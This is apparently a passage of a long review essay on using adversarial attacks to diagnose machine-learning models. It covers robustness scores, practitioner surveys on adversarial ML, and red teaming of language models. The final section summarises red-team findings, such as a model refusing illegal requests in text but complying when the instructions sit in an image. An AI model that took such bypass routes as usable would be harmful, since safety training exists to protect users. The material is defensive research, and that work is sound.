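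Each distance is only an upper limit, because a better attack might find a smaller change. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) ran three attacks on the same models in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, and the more elaborate ones consistently found smaller changes than the simplest. If an attack works badly on one of two models, that model will look more robust than it is.

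### Counterfactual distances as a score

"Organization C" looks for errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and generates counterfactual explanations of how to correct the errors. Its engineers can also turn the distances to these counterfactuals into a robustness score. The company uses a faster version of a method that Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) introduced in *CERTIFAI*.

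The original method needs only the model's outputs. It starts with random inputs that get a different output from the original and keeps the closest ones. It then changes some of their values, swaps values between them and repeats the selection. The robustness score is the average distance from each input x to the best counterfactual c* that the search finds:

CERScore = E[ d(x, c*) ]

To compare models trained on different data, Sharma and colleagues divide this by the average distance between two inputs of the same class:

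NCERScore = E[ d(x, c*) ] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) within class k ]

The normalised score is 0.2 if the average counterfactual is 2 away from its input and two inputs of the same class are typically 10 apart. Sharma and colleagues trained three kinds of model on measurements of 150 iris flowers, and all three were 95.67% accurate. The decision tree scored 0.132 and the neural network 0.241, so the score can distinguish between models with the same accuracy.

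It is less clear that a higher score is always better. A model that rejects every application has no counterfactuals at all, so nobody can fool it, but it is useless. For a rejected applicant, a large distance also means that a lot has to change before she is accepted. Sharma and colleagues call the average distance within a group its burden:

Burden(g) = E[ d(x, c*) ] over the members of group g

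They suggest a developer could treat a larger burden for women than for men as evidence of unfairness. The same distance can therefore count for a model in a robustness test and against it in a fairness audit.

Burden is slightly more diagnostic because it shows which group is affected, though not why. The counterfactuals may not explain much either. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) points out that CERTIFAI minimises only distance and ignores properties such as sparsity (changing few features). The closest counterfactual may therefore change a dozen fields slightly, making it hard for an engineer to tell which ones mattered.

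### What an average leaves out

Suppose Organization D's team tests two models on the same five violent images. The distances are invented.

| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Smallest | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Going by the mean, the team would choose model A. But with the step size from the earlier example, a single step changes image 5 enough to fool model A, and the mean doesn't show this. The median is even worse for finding such faults, because it increases A's lead from 0.12 to 0.5. Medians suited Etmann and colleagues, who wanted to compare whole models without a few outliers distorting the result, but the outlier is the most useful result for a team looking for faults.

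Reporting the smallest distance would reverse the ranking, but it would still be a score. To diagnose the model, an engineer has to find out why image 5 is so fragile. She can't learn this from the altered image, because the attack changed every pixel value by the same amount. She could instead cover one region of the original at a time and see when the model stops detecting violence. If that happens when she covers a website's logo in the corner, she can remove the logo from 200 other violent images and count how many the model then misses.

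The attack helps her choose which image to open. This takes almost no extra work, because the team has to calculate every distance anyway to get the average. Bhatt and colleagues mention only the average, although the team may have looked at individual images too. Random sampling limits what the team could find by looking at them. If one violent image in 100 has the logo, a random sample of 100 violent images will contain no logos about 37% of the time.

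*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) raises the separate objection that neither adversarial robustness nor counterfactual distance is enough to judge how a model will cope with changes that occur in real use. A tiny, coordinated change to 10,000 pixel values would hardly ever happen by accident, whereas poor lighting is common and changes an image much more.

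There is still some demand for scores. Organization C found that clients would ideally like an explainability score alongside measures of fairness and robustness, so it developed one. *Quality Assurance in MLOps Setting* (2022), an industrial perspective, reduces robustness testing to pass or fail.

### One misread forum post

"Organization E" is the company whose quality assurance team takes mislabelled forum posts and looks for the smallest change that corrects the label. To decide which words to alter first, the engineers calculate

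importance of word i = ∂f_y(x) / ∂xᵢ

where f_y is the model's confidence in the label y that it gave the post x. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the formula describes how the confidence responds to small changes in those numbers. The engineers measure the size of a change as a distance between embeddings, but Bhatt and colleagues note that counting edits to the text would be equally valid.

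In an invented example, a model labels the post "The room was not bad" negative, and "bad" has an importance of 0.6 while "not" has only 0.1. An engineer changes "bad" to "great", and the label flips to positive. But "The room was not great" is a complaint, so the model is wrong again. It seems to be ignoring "not". The engineer can infer this from seeing which word changed, but not from the number of words changed.

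This is closer to a diagnosis than Organization D's average is, but it is still a suspicion based on one post. The engineer would need many sentences containing "not" to confirm it.

### Testing filed under training

Bhatt and colleagues discuss Organizations D and E under the heading "Adversarial Training". The term normally means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. But both cases are tests, and Bhatt and colleagues don't say whether either company retrained a model on the results. Their table of eight uses lists only Organization D's case as adversarial. It lists Organization E's as feature importance, presumably because the engineers rank words.

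All three companies were looking for a small change that alters a model's output, but someone counting from the table would conclude that one use in eight involved an attack. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) also uses labels loosely. It includes checks with random or invalid input under "adversarial perturbation", although nobody has designed such input to fool the model.

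The companies' purposes don't fully match the definition of attack-based diagnosis either. Organization D's team wanted accurate detection "under the threat of adversarial examples", which is partly a security aim, though the team also used the score to choose between models. Organization E was debugging known errors. Organization C cared about quality, but Bhatt and colleagues describe its engineers comparing models, not studying what a model relies on.

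### More convincing to whom?

Organization D also found that its more robust models had "more convincing" gradient explanations, meaning that the maps showed the model focusing on relevant parts of the image. Bhatt and colleagues don't say who was convinced or how anyone checked. They nevertheless conclude that robustness improves such maps, citing the paper by Etmann and colleagues among other research.

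That paper measures how closely a map resembles the image:

alignment(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

Ψ is the model's score for the label it chose. The numerator multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, sums the results and takes the absolute value, and the denominator is the overall size of the gradient. On photographs, more robust models had higher alignment. A map that looks like the photograph is easier to read but may not help anyone find a fault. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

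In a broader test, *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) applied nine explanation methods to 12 image models and checked whether the resulting maps highlighted the object people had marked in each image. Robust models did significantly better with gradient-based methods, but not with the other two families of methods. If robust models relied on more relevant parts of the image, the other methods should probably have shown it too. The improvement may therefore have more to do with how readable the gradient is than with what the model uses.

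*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) supports this reading by showing that adversarial training implicitly penalises large gradients, which leaves maps with fewer highlighted pixels. However, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) finds that the gradients of adversarially trained models are also more faithful explanations than those of standard models. Both findings can be true, since removing noise from a map could make it more accurate as well as sparser.

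Adversarial training produced clearer maps in the models that Nourelahi and colleagues tested, but it made the models much less accurate. ResNet-50, a common network, classified 76% of ordinary images correctly after standard training but only 56% after adversarial training. A moderation team would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for better explanations.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from standard and adversarially trained models without being told which was which. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings are a suitable measure of how convincing a map is, but they can't show whether it would help Organization D's engineers find more faults, and a convincing map of a faulty model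 could do harm.

### Test suites for language

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe a more systematic way of testing with altered inputs in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their method, CheckList, has users draw up a grid. The rows are abilities that a language model needs, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative.
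- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Templates turn one idea into hundreds of sentences. For the invented forum post, an engineer could combine several ways of saying "not" with a list of adjectives and measure how often the model gets the sentences wrong. CheckList has all four marks of a systematic search, because the grid defines the range, the templates provide a sampling rule, and users can save the tests and rerun them on a new model. Most of the changes are ordinary ones, not optimised to fool the model, so CheckList isn't an attack in the strict sense. Ribeiro and colleagues say it can't be used directly for worst-case security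 problems.

The researchers tried the method with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. Customers had used the model for some time, and the team already tested it with its own benchmarks, including one for negation. In about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them, with the researchers helping to write the code. The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. In the researchers' own tests, the model had failed on every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

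At the end of a successful session, the team told the researchers, who included a colleague from Microsoft Research, that it would definitely make CheckList part of its development cycle. The paper doesn't report whether it did.

In a controlled experiment, eighteen people with experience of language models spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions.

| Group (six people each) | Tests written | Sentences or pairs per test | Bugs worth fixing |
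|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which any team could write on paper. Participants themselves judged which bugs were worth fixing, but another person who later rated the same bugs got nearly identical results overall. The groups were small, so the slight advantage of templates over the list alone may be due to chance.

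*AutoTestForge* (2025) lists later applications of CheckList to machine translation, hate speech detection, clinical text and 12 types of language. These are research projects, so they are little evidence of whether product teams use it. Many teams could presumably benefit from it. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which draws on the experiences of more than 4,758 practitioners, found that practitioners report difficulty evaluating robustness.

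### Screws in old laptops

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a first-hand account from the Danish Technological Institute, where two of its authors work. The institute is developing robots that refurbish laptops, and a robot that misidentifies a screw can damage the laptop. The institute currently flips, blurs or brightens some of its training images but has no systematic way of finding failures. The paper describes a planned search for them.

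Their program adds a faint coloured spot near a labelled object and tries to minimise three quantities at once: the model's confidence in correct detections, its accuracy in locating the object, and the size of the change. The size is the share of the image affected multiplied by the relative strength of the colour. A spot that covers 2% of the image at half the maximum strength has a size of 0.01. The search keeps a range of spots that balance the three quantities differently, whereas Organization D's formula adds distance and loss.

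| Training images | Failures, planned search | Failures, random spots | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | Wrong label |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | Wrong label |
| Screws, other objects and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | Wrong position |

The last column adds information that a score alone would not, because an engineer would look for different causes depending on whether a model confuses screws with other parts or puts them in the wrong place. The search also revealed weaknesses short of failure. In one illustration, the model still recognises a screw, but the overlap between its predicted position and the true one falls from 0.92 to 0.78, which could be enough for the robot to need human help. The results don't explain what the model relied on, so an engineer would still have to investigate.

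The program was looking for failures, so the percentages don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. The percentages also come from images the models had been trained on, and the set was different for each model. Isaku and colleagues got the same ranking on 25 new images, which makes the comparison more credible. They recommend feeding the failures back into training. Adding the search to the institute's regular testing was still future work when they published.

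## Attacks understood as a security threat

The coloured spots in the Danish Technological Institute study were a test of quality, since nobody is trying to fool the institute's laptop robots. Researchers who survey practitioners about attacks usually ask about outsiders, and hardly ever ask whether practitioners attack their own models to find faults. Between 2020 and 2026, most of the practitioners they asked had more pressing worries than attacks by outsiders. Some knew little about attacks on models, and others had good reason to think that no outsider could or would attack theirs.

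### Security faults and quality faults

A team that sees an adversarial example as a security problem is concerned that somebody could use it to get a result they shouldn't have, so the team asks who could do this, what they would gain and how to stop them. If the team sees it as a quality problem, the concern is that the model responds to something it should ignore, regardless of who altered the input or why.

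The rejected loan applicant scores 18 and needs 33. Suppose, for this example only, that the model also adds 15 points if a form comes from the bank's head office, and that staff record where each form came from in a field applicants can't edit. Any one of three false entries would then get her the loan.

| False entry | New score | Can she make it? | Is the model's rule sensible? | Kind of fault |
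|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra pets | 34 | Yes | No | Security and quality |
| £15,000 of extra income | 33 | Yes | Yes | Security |
| Head office instead of her branch | 33 | No | No | Quality |

The remedies differ as well. The bank can catch invented income by checking payslips, and the model can keep using income. Asking for vet's bills would stop people inventing pets, but the model would still favour real pet owners, so the bank needs to remove the pets rule. A security team would have little reason to look at the head office field, but an engineer could still find that fault by running an attack on the bank's own copy of the model.

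### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. They spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to the business. Only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer about whether they secured their models. Of the other 25, 22 did not secure theirs. One security analyst was more concerned about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

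Each organisation also chose the attack that would affect it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger in the model | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
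| Adversarial example | Alters an input to the finished model | 2 |

The counts add up to 29 although each organisation had one choice, so there must be a small error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse.

The study can't show how much practitioners use adversarial examples to diagnose their models. The question behind the last row was which attack would do the most harm, and a bank could reasonably fear a leak of client data more than adversarial examples while still testing its models with altered inputs. The study also covered only failures caused by a malicious attacker, which left out corrupted inputs, changes in the data over time and adversarial examples that occur naturally. A team like Organisation E, which alters forum posts to debug its model, would have had nothing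 to report. The 22 organisations without security measures may have attacked their own models for other reasons.

One engineer came close to treating attacks as a question of quality. The engineer didn't expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know its expected performance and "potential failure modes". By contrast, many security analysts assumed that popular software for building models, such as TensorFlow, was already secure against attacks. That assumption would also be unhelpful for diagnosis, because flawless software can still train a faulty model, such as one that rewards pet ownership.

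### Incidents without an attacker

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. Before naming any particular attack, they asked about the most pressing security challenges. Respondents mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times, poisoning seven times, evasion (the security term for adversarial examples) three times and model stealing once.

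Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of an AI system, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning itself.

| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Even five is a generous count, because two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Only one of the 139 respondents described deliberate evasion, by job seekers trying to game a recruitment system. In the clearer of the two poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The true number may be a little higher, since nine descriptions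 were too vague to classify and up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience.

Another respondent recalled something "kind of like a poisoning attack". A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the data that a new model performed worse than its predecessor. The respondent had noticed that an accident can do the same damage as an attack, which is the basis for treating attacks as a quality problem.

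### "It may be a case of overfitting"

Later in the survey, Grosse and colleagues briefly described each attack without naming it, and asked how relevant it was and why. Fifty-four people explained why they considered evasion relevant. The most common reason, with 11 mentions, was its effect on the model's performance. Another six mentions came from people who thought evasion mattered but was not a security issue. One of them wrote that "it may be a case of overfitting", meaning that the model had learned details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

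This is the closest anyone in these surveys comes to seeing attacks as a way to diagnose a model, because the respondent took a successful attack as a clue to what the model had learned. The number of people who thought this way is uncertain because one reply could contain several reasons. The 17 mentions came from 11 to 17 people, or 20% to 31% of those who gave a reason.

The 11 mentions of performance are also ambiguous, because someone who worries that an attacker will make the model less accurate is still worrying about security. That person treats the attack as a way to diagnose the model only if they also ask what the model relies on. The six who said it wasn't a security issue are therefore better evidence than the 11. All of these answers concern attitudes, and the survey didn't ask whether anyone had constructed adversarial examples to test a model.

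Grosse and colleagues conclude that respondents conflated security with safety, by which they mean failures that no attacker caused. The distinction matters when a company decides whom to call after an incident. But the six respondents were not necessarily confused. A model that mislabels a slightly altered input has a weakness whether or not anyone exploits it, and overfitting is a reasonable first suspicion. Some other respondents clearly misunderstood the question. Five of those who called evasion irrelevant talked about training data, which evasion does not alter.

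### Doubts about the attacker

The people who called evasion irrelevant mostly gave reasons specific to their own situation. Of the 49 who gave reasons, 11 said an attacker couldn't access the inputs, 10 referred to their particular use of the model, and 7 doubted that anyone would bother. A respondent who worked with podcasts pointed out that the audio was stored with several distributors, so an attacker would have to corrupt it in several places.

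For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Interviewees drew their systems on a digital whiteboard and marked where threats might arise. Five didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked about them. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four thought the responsibility lay with others, such as the client. One who worked in medicine couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the model.

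Some of this confidence was weak. Six interviewees felt unsure about attacks once the interviewers raised the subject, and five of them had previously given it a low priority or not mentioned it. Several also began discussing ordinary security instead, including one who moved from reasoning about evasion to talking about the keys that protect a deployed system.

The interviewees used some techniques to improve quality that others use for defence. To improve its model, one team collected inputs on which the model was uncertain and trained a new version on them, which can also make attacks harder. Others had people review the data or the outputs, without attackers in mind. These teams were working on weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, though they hadn't found them by attacking. Bieringer and colleagues also created a category for interviewees who saw attacks as a feature of machine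 learning and not a bug, but they don't report how many fell into it.

These interviews include no large companies, which are more likely to have staff to spare for this kind of testing. Two multinationals declined to take part after assessing the risks.

### Why teams don't attack their own models

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked 21 data scientists, engineers and other practitioners what prevents them from defending their models. Their employers almost never required them to learn about attacks, and the available material was mostly research papers. They also had trouble assessing the risk to their own systems. Even if they wanted to act, they often didn't know who was responsible, because machine learning and security teams worked separately and companies prioritized other goals.

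Almost none of the interviewees had tested a model with attacks before release, or considered doing so, and none monitored live models for attacks. This is better evidence about diagnosis than the 2020 figures, because a team can test a model this way without believing that anyone will attack it. Still, the interviewers raised the subject in a conversation about security, and engineers like those at Organisation E might not think of their tests as attacks. Mink and colleagues aimed to identify the obstacles people face, not to measure how common each practice is, and they recruited through Upwork, a platform for freelancers.

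Some of these obstacles should hinder diagnosis less than others. Some defences make a model less accurate, but attacking a copy of the model and examining the results doesn't change the original. The division between teams may matter more, since several interviewees believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields. A data scientist who thinks so will probably leave attack software to the security team, which may not know which features a loan model ought to use. She might be more willing to run it herself if someone presented it as a quality test, though none of these studies tried that.

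### Who can reach the model

Practitioners who think an attack is impossible are sometimes right. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, each about one of their projects, to find out how often outsiders have the access that attacks require.

| What outsiders can do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
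| Submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| Submit inputs only | 7.4% |
| None of the listed forms of access | 25.1% |
| Other combinations | 9.6% |
| Unknown, because of missing answers | 25.1% |

Attacks like the one Organisation D's team runs on its own detector require knowledge of the model's internals. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for this, but 34.6% were exposed to black-box attacks, in which an attacker without that knowledge can learn by trying inputs and watching the results.

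Most of the published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries from outside, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 29% allowed at least 100 or set no limit. Most of the remaining respondents did not answer.

These figures partly support the practitioners who said attackers lacked access. They cover only the channels practitioners know about, and there may be others. A crude attack can also succeed with very few queries. For example, an applicant who hears from a friend that the bank favors pet owners can use this with one form and no mathematics. One of the 2022 interviewees described a real case, in which criminals exploited gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

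### Awareness in 2025 and 2026

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, is the most recent and the smallest of these studies. It surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, five of whom said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Of the eight who answered a question about which attack on a neural network they thought most typical, five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs (adversarial examples) and one chose reverse engineering. Poisoning was also well ahead of adversarial examples in 2020.

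Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, whereas a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Kakkad and colleagues infer that machine learning engineers need security education. They may be right, but the statistical evidence is fragile. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for security and 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. With only 12 participants, there is little difference between 0.035 and 0.056. The researchers tested six such links, and a common correction for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

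The sample is also a poor guide to how much practitioners in general know, because the researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, whose attendees are likely to think about attacks. Given that date, some of the answers may also be much older than the publication.

In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried two security puzzles. In one, they had to feed a bakery's chatbot misleading data until it could no longer recognise a certain cookie. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security were unrelated. That is encouraging for teaching, but the students weren't asked the same questions as the professionals, so the result doesn't show whether they know more.

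*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also says that practitioners' awareness is generally low and that even those who know the risks struggle to evaluate their own models. However, it bases this on earlier studies, not a survey of its own. The recent claims of low awareness therefore depend heavily on answers that practitioners gave in 2023 or before.

### Ignorance or sound judgement

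Low concern about attacks could mean that practitioners don't understand them, or that they understand their own situation well enough to see that the risk is small. There is evidence for both.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, found low security awareness in an online survey. Grosse and colleagues report that the survey had 83 participants, while Kakkad and colleagues report 72. Awareness was higher among people who had worked with machine learning longer, but was unrelated to their level of academic education. The awareness score also covered privacy and ordinary cybersecurity, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean someone knows nothing about attacks on models.

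In the 2022 survey, the 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more concerned about the real attacks in the survey than the other 99, but they were no more likely to have experienced one. This suggests that low concern doesn't come only from good judgement, although the difference could also arise because worried people read up on the subject, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents as a group rated a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model, significantly less relevant than the real ones, so they weren't simply guessing.

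The respondents' judgement may be sound, since many gave reasons that fit how their systems work, and the 2023 figures show that such restrictions on access are common. A company can also deal with a threat outside the model. For example, a bank that checks payslips has less need for a model that can detect invented incomes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) criticises earlier work for neglecting changes to the larger system and how managers decide whether a risk is acceptable.

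But practitioners don't seem to have limited outsiders' access because they understood the danger. In the 2023 survey, knowledge of AI security was unrelated to how much access outsiders had. Many models are probably closed for business reasons, which would protect them from some attacks even if their owners had never heard of those attacks. Practitioners who report restricted access on a questionnaire may therefore have judged the risk well or may not know about it.

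Lack of access is a stronger argument for low concern than lack of motive, because a team can check who has access, whereas judging motive depends on what the practitioner can imagine. Lack of motive is fairly convincing for an internal sales forecast but much less so for a loan model, where anyone who fools the model gets money. About a quarter of the teams in the 2023 survey could reasonably dismiss evasion by outsiders because outsiders lacked access. The one-third that let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs would need another argument.

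These arguments give a team no reason to avoid attacking its own model. The team has the model's internals and the data, can run as many queries as its budget allows, and wants to find faults. The podcast company could alter a recording in its own office without breaking into a distributor. Even if a practitioner is right that nobody will ever attack her model, it may still rely on the wrong things.

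## Red teaming and debugging in language model teams

Almost none of the 21 practitioners in the 2023 study by Mink and colleagues had attacked their own models before release. Studies and company accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe people whose job is to red-team language models, which means trying to get harmful, biased or forbidden output from them. Their work usually shows that a model fails, but much less often shows why. Teams that build applications on language models debug mainly by reading outputs and logs and rewriting the model's instructions. The published findings from interviews with these teams don't mention explanation tools like SHAP.

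Attacking a language model can take less technical skill than attacking an image detector. Organisation D's team had to calculate how each pixel affected its detector's loss, but a red teamer can attack a language model by rewording the prompt (the written request given to the model). Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that simple methods often work as well as such calculations and sometimes better. But simple methods tell a team less about the model. Organisation E's calculation ranked the words in a post by their effect on the output, whereas a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse) shows a team only that the prompt worked.

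### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mainly to look for ordinary security holes and evasion attacks. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It now also looks for harmful content, and imitates ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. Much of the team's work is therefore a test of quality.

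The team chooses its targets by identifying the harm a product could do, then working out how it might happen. The same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. The team also considers what the model can do. For example, hiding instructions in a code is pointless if a small model can't read it. In fields such as medicine, the team has relied on specialists to judge answers that neither it nor another language model could assess.

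For each failure, the team describes the system it tested, the person it imitated, the steps it took, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact. The paper gives five cases.

| What the team tested | Whom it imitated | Weakness recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model that reads images would help with illegal activities | Malicious user | Insufficient safety training |
| Whether a language model could run scams | Scammer | Insufficient safety training |
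| How a chatbot responds to someone in distress | Distressed user | Improper safety training |
| How an image generator depicts bosses and secretaries | Average user | Model bias |
| Whether a video application had conventional security holes | Malicious user | A known type of software flaw, from an outdated component |

The entry for the video application includes the cause of the failure, which the developers addressed by updating the component and cutting it off from the network. The entries about safety training include little beyond the fact that the training didn't prevent the failure, so an engineer couldn't tell from them what to change. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they "have little insight into why" a prompt produced harmful content, or into which other prompts would do the same.

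The first case is slightly more informative because the team compared text and image inputs. The model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions were in an image. That gives developers a reason to look at how they trained the model on images.

The red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for reducing them. Only one of the five cases, the video application, has a reported fix. Microsoft put its Phi-3 family of language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many findings product teams fixed overall. They all work at Microsoft, which may not have wanted to publish unfixed findings.

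### "The last pass"

Red teamers in China described less support from their employers. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people, including company red teamers, outside contractors, engineers who also did red teaming and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven interviewees said that red teaming started only once the software existed, and four said it happened just before release. Ren and colleagues call this "the last pass". At that stage a serious finding can delay the product. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, which defends the system, win. Another tested weather forecasting software and found that his team could pause the sensors connected to it. The defenders couldn't fix this because the flaw was in the system's architecture, and managers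 ordered the attacks to stop.

That reaction gives red teamers a reason not to look too hard for causes. Developers can often block a single bad output with a filter, but fixing a cause in the architecture requires expensive rework. Red teamers may also lack the standing to insist on it. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

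In industry, managers or regulators often set the targets. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any. Such a list defines the range of the search and is easy to reuse, so the testing has at least two of the four marks of a systematic search. However, testers who work from a list can only find harms that somebody has already thought of.

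Eleven red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which interviewees called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Microsoft's team, by contrast, says automation let it move away from fully manual testing. Its software generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the responses. The team may be more satisfied because it developed the software for its own work.

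Findings go through fewer handoffs when the same people attack a model and repair it. An engineer who worked on an app for trying on clothes said her team divided up the simulated attacks each day, then reported where and how to fix the problems. But another interviewee thought that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to search where the developers would expect.

These accounts come mostly from red teamers. Ren and colleagues interviewed few people who could speak for the developers who receive the findings, and those developers might say that some findings were trivial or impossible to act on.

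### Borrowed lists of harms

Many red teamers start from public datasets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets, 15 of them PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed, so the findings reflect research practice more than company practice.

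Ten of the 22 people had reused existing datasets, along with the definitions of harm that earlier researchers had chosen. They seldom questioned these definitions, though one removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with the labels. People who made their own datasets had to choose what to include. One team collected stigmas by asking people and reviewing papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

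The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer. It can mislead if many prompts are nearly the same, and one interviewee complained that most of the harmful requests in a popular dataset were rewordings of each other. Suppose 60 out of 100 prompts reword one request and the other 40 each ask for something different. A model that complies with the first request and refuses everything else has an attack success rate of 60%, but it fails on only one of 41 distinct requests, about 2%. If developers train it to refuse that request too, the rate falls from 60% to zero, which overstates the improvement.

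Deciding whether an answer is harmful is also difficult. A model may respond to a dangerous question with instructions that don't work, and interviewees weren't sure whether this counted as a failure. Many left the decision to another language model because there were too many answers to read, with over two million interactions in one competition.

None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, but *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine studies from 2025 and 2026 in which domain experts did the testing. Nineteen of the interviewees studied single requests, although some pointed out that a model may refuse at first and comply later in the conversation. A team that reuses their datasets would miss such failures.

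### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether red teaming makes models safer or mainly reassures people. They examined six public exercises on models including GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They say that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", though they accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

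The six exercises had little in common. Some developers used experts, and two exercises went on for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce. Only half the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. Developers often gave no details of how they had reduced the risks, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems had been fixed.

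None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to a decision not to release the model. This is limited evidence that the exercises were for show, because a developer that fixes the faults has less reason to withhold the model. The researchers also found their cases through public reports and news stories, so they may have missed companies that quietly cancelled a model. In all six cases, they credit red teaming with revealing harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

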